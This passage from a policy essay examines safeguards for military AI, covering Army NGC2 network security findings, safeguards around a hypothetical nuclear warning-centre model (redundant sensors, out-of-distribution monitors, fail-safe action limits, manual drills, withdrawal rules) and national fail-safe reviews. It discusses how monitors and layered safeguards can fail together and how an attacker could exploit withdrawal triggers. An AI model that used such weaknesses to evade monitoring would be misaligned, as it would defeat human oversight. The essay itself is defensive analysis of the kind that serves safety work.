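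Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that developers had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, as saying that the process had helped triage vulnerabilities and that mitigations were in place. His claim is weaker than the headline's, because a mitigation can reduce a risk without removing the fault. Neither the Army nor the companies published a retest of each finding.

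Later assessments answer only part of the question. The Army's test command reported that an exercise in January and February 2026 had validated key capabilities, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). It left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to future tests. In May, 11 cyber red-team units attacked the network during a larger exercise, Ivy Mass. The lessons in Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) are mostly about jamming. The attackers did best when they only partly weakened communications, because soldiers then blamed their own equipment and didn't switch on their sensing gear. The article does not report whether users could still open files above their clearance.

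By July, Army officials had told Axios that every outside application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the network. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This is better evidence that problems are being fixed than the October 2025 statements were, but it still comes from the Army and doesn't establish that the access controls and user logs now work.

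The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has not publicly filled this gap. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate entry for NGC2 among its Army programmes. Classified tests may have settled the matter, but from the public record we can conclude only that the Army has reduced some of the risk.

The Army has meanwhile begun to expand the network. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that a July exercise with about 10,000 soldiers exposed overheating hardware, lost connections and incomplete data, and that the division's commander called the system "ready, but not done". *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps was receiving a baseline version in September. The GAO's August recommendations addressed the missing long-term schedule and cost estimate, not security.

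### Accepting risk under pressure

The Army has said openly that it wants speed. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* quotes a speaker at the July exercise who called it a test of "decision speed at the operational level, at scale". *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) quotes a battalion commander who wants to give soldiers a "less than perfect solution" and fix it quickly with their feedback. That approach worked for the overheating antennas, which soldiers cooled with wet T-shirts, but soldiers can't give feedback about an intruder no one has detected.

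CSET's *Outpaced* argues that opaque security procedures delay approval without making systems safer and discourage commercial innovation. That is a good reason to speed up the paperwork, but not to release software before anyone has collected the evidence.

In December 2024 the Air Force approved full deployment of DCAPES, software for planning military operations, even though its testers had departed from the approved plan and had not collected the data needed to judge the software's effectiveness, suitability or resistance to cyberattack, according to DOT&E's *Deliberate and Crisis Action Planning and Execution System (DCAPES) Increment 2B*. The Army was more careful with earlier command-post software. DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment (CPCE)* describes a conditional release. The Army would lift the conditions only after the programme had shown that the key deficiencies were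 resolved, and the release order also required a test to verify the corrections.

Pressure can also affect the risk rating. In the launcher example, an assessor who uses the 3 percent estimate would rate the risk Serious, and one who uses the upper end of the range would rate it High. When an operation is a week away, choosing the lower figure is easier than collecting more pictures. The users' representative may not object, because the users want the tool. The assessor should report the range, and the red team should be able to send its own estimate directly to the official who signs.

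When waiting is impossible, a commander could borrow the concept of "event risk" from MIL-STD-882, which defines it as the risk from a particular hardware and software configuration during one event, such as a test. The commander could seek approval to use one version of the launcher model for a single operation, with its marks barred from the target list. The approval would expire when the operation ended or the model changed. It should also list the tests nobody has done, so that the next official doesn't assume the model passed them.

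## Handling errors that appear after deployment

Suppose an official accepts the residual risk of the warning centre's AI model and releases it. Two years later, the model's score jumps to 97 although no attack is under way. No test had revealed the cause, so the safeguards around the model have to limit the harm before anyone knows what went wrong.

### Seeing the error in time

The earliest safeguard is a second sensor that works on different physics. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared satellite, but a radar detects echoes from solid objects and should find nothing there. This check is weaker if the two sensors are not fully independent. For example, the model might tell the radar where to search, and the radar's software might accept fainter echoes in that spot. Or the officer might see the data from both sensors only as combined tracks in one file, so that a mistake in the file looks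 like agreement between the sensors.

Two accurate sensors also can't establish what a rocket is for. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and took it for a possible missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that whether a launch is a threat depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack. An officer therefore needs information from outside the sensors, such as a list of announced launches.

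Agahi also describes how AI could prevent false alarms. Software could compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or recognise readings typical of a faulty sensor. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. But the officer would lose the evidence if such a filter wrongly rejected a real missile, so labelling doubtful tracks would be safer than deleting them.

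The next safeguard is a monitor that compares each input with the model's training data and withholds the score if the input is too unfamiliar. If the monitor flags one ordinary check in 10,000, the officer gets about one false alarm a week. If it flags one in 1,000, the officer gets about ten a week and will probably stop paying attention. The monitor would rarely catch realistic exercise data, like the data that caused NORAD's false alarm in 1979. It may also fail on the same inputs as the model if engineers build it from the same neural network.

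The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that there are no real data from a nuclear conflict, so a real nuclear attack would also be unfamiliar. The monitor might then withhold the score when the officer most needs a warning. It should therefore direct the officer to the raw sensor data and never cancel an alert.

### Limiting what a score can set off

*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a 1958 memorandum in which the US Air Force's chief of staff described a "Fail Safe" concept for bombers. Bombers could take off on a warning but would continue to their targets only on a specific order. If no order came, for whatever reason, they would turn back.

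The warning centre could apply the same principle by sorting actions according to how hard they are to undo. When a score is high, the system could call the duty officer without anyone's approval. Putting crews on alert would require the officer's approval and confirmation from a second sensor. The system would not be allowed to send a bomber past its turning point, however high the score.

Even an action that people can undo, such as putting forces on alert, may do harm because an opponent may see it and respond. The rule that bombers turn back unless they receive an order to continue also has a drawback in a real war, since an enemy can make them turn back by destroying the radio links. Missiles have no point at which they turn back, so a mistaken launch is much harder to correct.

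The officer also needs time to check the score and other data to check it against. Because people under pressure often accept a machine's mistakes, the centre could have the officer record a judgement from the raw data before the score appears. This protection fails if the raw display uses the same combined file as the score, or if a colleague calls out the score first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that campaigns to reduce nuclear risks, warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI could speed up decisions so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

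### Working without the AI

Officers who no longer trust the score have to do the sorting themselves. They may struggle to return to the old procedure, though it is still formally available. After two years, many of the people who knew it may have moved to other posts, and the centre may have cut staff because the model was doing the sorting. Perhaps nobody has adapted the old displays to the newest satellite.

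The centre can test whether staff can manage without the model by running some shifts each month with the score switched off. These drills should include simulated attacks with as much data as a real one, because one of Agahi's reasons for using AI is that analysts may be unable to process the data fast enough in a crisis. If the staff can't manage without the model, it is no longer just an aid, and the centre should tell the official who accepted the risk.

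A red team can use an isolated copy of the system to look for hidden connections between its safeguards. It can remove the model completely and see what else stops working. It can then corrupt one data source at a time and count how many safeguards this affects. If one bad file misleads the radar check, the monitor and the manual display, the three safeguards on the centre's diagram effectively count as one.

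The last defence is authority to withdraw the system. The duty officer should be able to stop using the score immediately, without asking anyone, but restoring it should require approval from someone outside the programme. It helps to agree in advance on what triggers a withdrawal, for example any score above 90 with no attack under way. Otherwise a commander may have to decide whether to withdraw the system in the middle of an operation, on the advice of the people who chose it.

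Going back to the previous version is quicker than repairing the new one, but the previous version may contain the same fault. If several centres use the same model, an attacker who knows what triggers its withdrawal could also force them all onto manual procedures minutes before a strike. Withdrawal should therefore remove only the model's score and leave the sensors, communications and alert forces unchanged.

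### Learning from an incident

The false score raises the risk estimate even before anyone explains it. The centre has made about 1.05 million checks in two years, at one a minute. With no failures, the upper limit would be about 1.5 false alarms a year, at 95 percent confidence. With one failure, the 3 in the 3/n rule becomes about 4.7, and the limit rises to about 2.4 a year. Whoever accepted the risk based on the lower figure should have to decide again whether to accept it.

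To find the cause, investigators need the raw sensor data from that night, the exact version of the model and its settings, and a record of what the screen showed and what the officer did. Raw satellite data take up a lot of space, so the centre might delete them after a month but automatically save a copy of the last few hours whenever the score passes 90 or an officer overrules it. Saving the data behind overruled scores matters because a mistake that someone catches may otherwise leave no record, as happened at NORAD. Neither the programme office nor the supplier should be able to edit the saved copy.

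The investigators should work for neither party, though both will have to help explain the system. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force normally holds a safety investigation, whose investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate one that produces a public report. The same arrangement would suit a warning centre, because an officer who expects a reprimand like Petrov's has a reason to keep quiet. However, outsiders may never see the most candid findings.

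Other users need a warning well before the investigation ends. The two Patriot shootings of 2003 were ten days apart, far less time than most investigations take, although their causes differed and a warning about the first might not have prevented the second. Secrecy also makes it harder to alert others when a warning centre and an unclassified supply office use the same commercial model. The centre could limit its report to the symptom, for example that a certain version counts repeated sensor data as new detections, but even that would be useful to an enemy who obtained it.

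The red team then writes new tests based on the incident, as it would for an error found before release. Without these tests, the fault could return in the next version.

Public rules are clearer about switching AI off than about reporting what it did. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, NATO's 2021 AI strategy and the Political Declaration on military AI all call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of them specifies who must investigate, which other users must be told or how soon. Under Britain's JSP 936, the responsible AI officer would at least be an obvious person to report to.

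US forces have long reported nuclear weapon accidents under code words such as "Broken Arrow", and less serious safety faults as "Dull Sword". Public documents don't make clear whether a false AI score in a warning centre would count as either, though classified rules may cover it. There also seems to be no public register of military AI incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether commands share what they learn from incidents with each other.

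### Fail-safe reviews in the United States

Safeguards can decay without anyone noticing, so someone has to check all of them from time to time. A fail-safe review is a state's own review of its safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken nuclear use. Typical safeguards include coded locks on weapons and the rule that no one person can launch a weapon. As far as Berghofer knows, the United States is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states to have done a comprehensive review of this kind, and it has done two.

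Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up the first, which ran from 1990 to 1992, after Senator Sam Nunn pressed for it. The committee, chaired by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, was asked to assess both halves of the always/never rule and look for better safeguards. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee protected its independence by hearing experts from outside government, using red teams and considering dissenting views. Most of its findings remain classified, and NTI's summary of the rest does not describe what the red teams found.

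The public recommendations include stricter reliability standards for personnel, agreements to consult other countries about nuclear weapons incidents, and crisis communications among several states. The committee also considered two devices that would limit the harm from an error nobody had foreseen:

- Coded control devices are electronic locks that require a code before a crew can launch. NTI found compelling evidence that the Pentagon added them to its ballistic missile submarines, and secondary sources date the completion to 1996 or 1997.
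- Post-launch destruct devices would destroy a missile or bomb after a mistaken launch. A study group produced five options, but there is little public information about what the committee recommended or what the Pentagon did.

A destruct device is attractive because it could still work after every other safeguard had failed. But an enemy who learned how to trigger it could destroy a whole retaliatory strike in flight.

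*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use, but public evidence exists for very few of them. Besides the submarine locks, NTI found a statement that the Pentagon had acted to clarify procedures for emergency action messages, the coded orders to nuclear forces. The review clearly led to one lasting change, but outsiders can't judge the rest.

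Congress mandated the second review in December 2021, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, and told the Pentagon to model it on the first. The second review covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of and assess attacks. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* lists mistaken use after a false warning among the dangers the review was meant to reduce. The review ended in 2024, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*.

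In October 2025 Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet heard the results, but NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that it was briefed. NTI is probably right, since it worked with Congress on the mandate and its page is more recent. No findings appear to be public, so we can't tell how closely the reviewers examined AI. The passage of the act that Berghofer quotes cites new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The reviewers finished more than a year before the Pentagon adopted its 30-day goal for deploying new models, so they can't have assessed its effects.

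In its September 2026 article, NTI calls for a new generation of reviews that take AI into account. It argues that earlier reviews may have relied on three assumptions that AI undermines: systems behave largely as designed, human judgement stays central, and engineers can test the technology adequately. NTI also wants governments to look beyond command and control, because AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting can shape how leaders interpret a warning.

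Shanahan's concern about language-model text in intelligence assessments supports the wider scope. But about 30 years passed between the two American reviews, and the first took two years, which is long enough for any verdict on a particular model to be out of date when published. A periodic review is better suited to matters that outlast any one model, such as who can withdraw a model, when staff last worked without it, and which safeguards share a data source.

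### Proposals to other nuclear states

In February 2023, a group of former officials and experts from North America and Europe called on all nuclear-armed states to review their own safeguards. NTI and its partners have since held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. A state can carry out such a review without a treaty, negotiation or verification, and can keep the results secret. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but it also means a rival can't tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

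British officials opposed an independent review on the American model when they met a delegation from NTI and the European Leadership Network in London in October 2024, according to a summary by NTI (2026). They said that Britain has a continuous internal review and that the United States independently reviews British arrangements every year. The American review is valuable, but Britain uses American Trident missiles, so the reviewers may share assumptions with the designers.

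France publishes more about its system, the *Contrôle gouvernemental*. Its defence code separates the people who would carry out a nuclear order from those responsible for security, and the government reports to Parliament on how the system works. According to Berghofer, the last substantial update, in 2024, dealt with new threats to information systems. French officials see the system as specific to France and tend to avoid the term "fail-safe". Berghofer suggested that France and Britain describe their safeguards in papers for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers could begin with a glossary, because "fail-safe" is also hard to translate into Chinese and Russian.

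Less public information is available on the other states. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop in New Delhi that included both serving and former Indian officials, though attending a workshop does not commit a government to a review. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) describes an online workshop a month later, where the Pakistani participants were former officials and experts.

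The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group and four other organisations issued the most recent joint appeal, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), in February. They asked all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, and the five NPT nuclear powers to consider a joint statement. The signatories include a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former head of Pakistan's army. The NPT conference then ended without consensus on an outcome document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The five powers could have made a statement without that consensus, so its absence isn't evidence that they rejected the idea.

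Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on other nuclear issues. Presidents Biden and Xi set a modest precedent in late 2024 when they agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. But a state could keep that promise without ever having its staff practise working a shift without AI.

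### Slower decisions and deterrence

Most of these safeguards take time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes American policy as launch on warning, meaning that leaders may retaliate before the enemy's missiles land, and estimates that they could have less than 20 minutes to decide. The figures below are invented to illustrate how leaders might use that time.

| | Missile from another continent | Missile from a nearby submarine |
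|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Detecting the launch and passing on the warning | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Sending the order and launching in reply | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Left for the decision | 18 minutes | None |
| Left after waiting 8 minutes for radar | 10 minutes | None |

Waiting for radar takes almost half the decision time in the first column. Critics of slower decisions worry that an enemy might hope to destroy missiles in their silos before anyone could order a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In deterrence theory, a threat is more believable if the country making it can't easily back down, and a machine that retaliates automatically would make backing down harder.

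A machine that retaliates automatically would also act on a false warning, with nobody able to stop it. NTI's paper *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliation highly risky and recommends avoiding it. The machine deters an opponent only if the opponent knows about it and believes it would retaliate, but the danger of a false warning exists either way.

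The strength of the deterrence objection depends on whether enough weapons would survive an attack. In the second column, leaders have no time to decide however good the model is, so deterrence already has to depend on forces that can retaliate afterwards. A country with submarines hidden at sea can accept the eight-minute wait. The wait is more dangerous if a country's weapons are easy to find, or if the first explosions would kill its leaders or cut their communications. AI could increase that danger. The Federation of American Scientists lists the erosion of assured second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack, among the hazards of using AI in nuclear command.

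Outside nuclear command, slowing a system down does not always make it safer. A missile-defence crew with one minute to react may intercept nothing if it turns off the automatic mode. The crew could instead keep automatic fire for ballistic missiles and require a person's decision for anything that might be an aircraft. This rule might have saved the Tornado's crew in 2003, but it would not have saved the F/A-18's pilot that year, because in that case the Patriot system was responding to a false ballistic-missile track.

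For nuclear forces, leaders can quickly take steps they can reverse, such as moving bombers out of danger, and take longer to decide on a launch. If a country's missiles would be destroyed before a check could be finished, a faster AI model does not fix that weakness. Moving more weapons to submarines would reduce it, but that takes years and a great deal of money.
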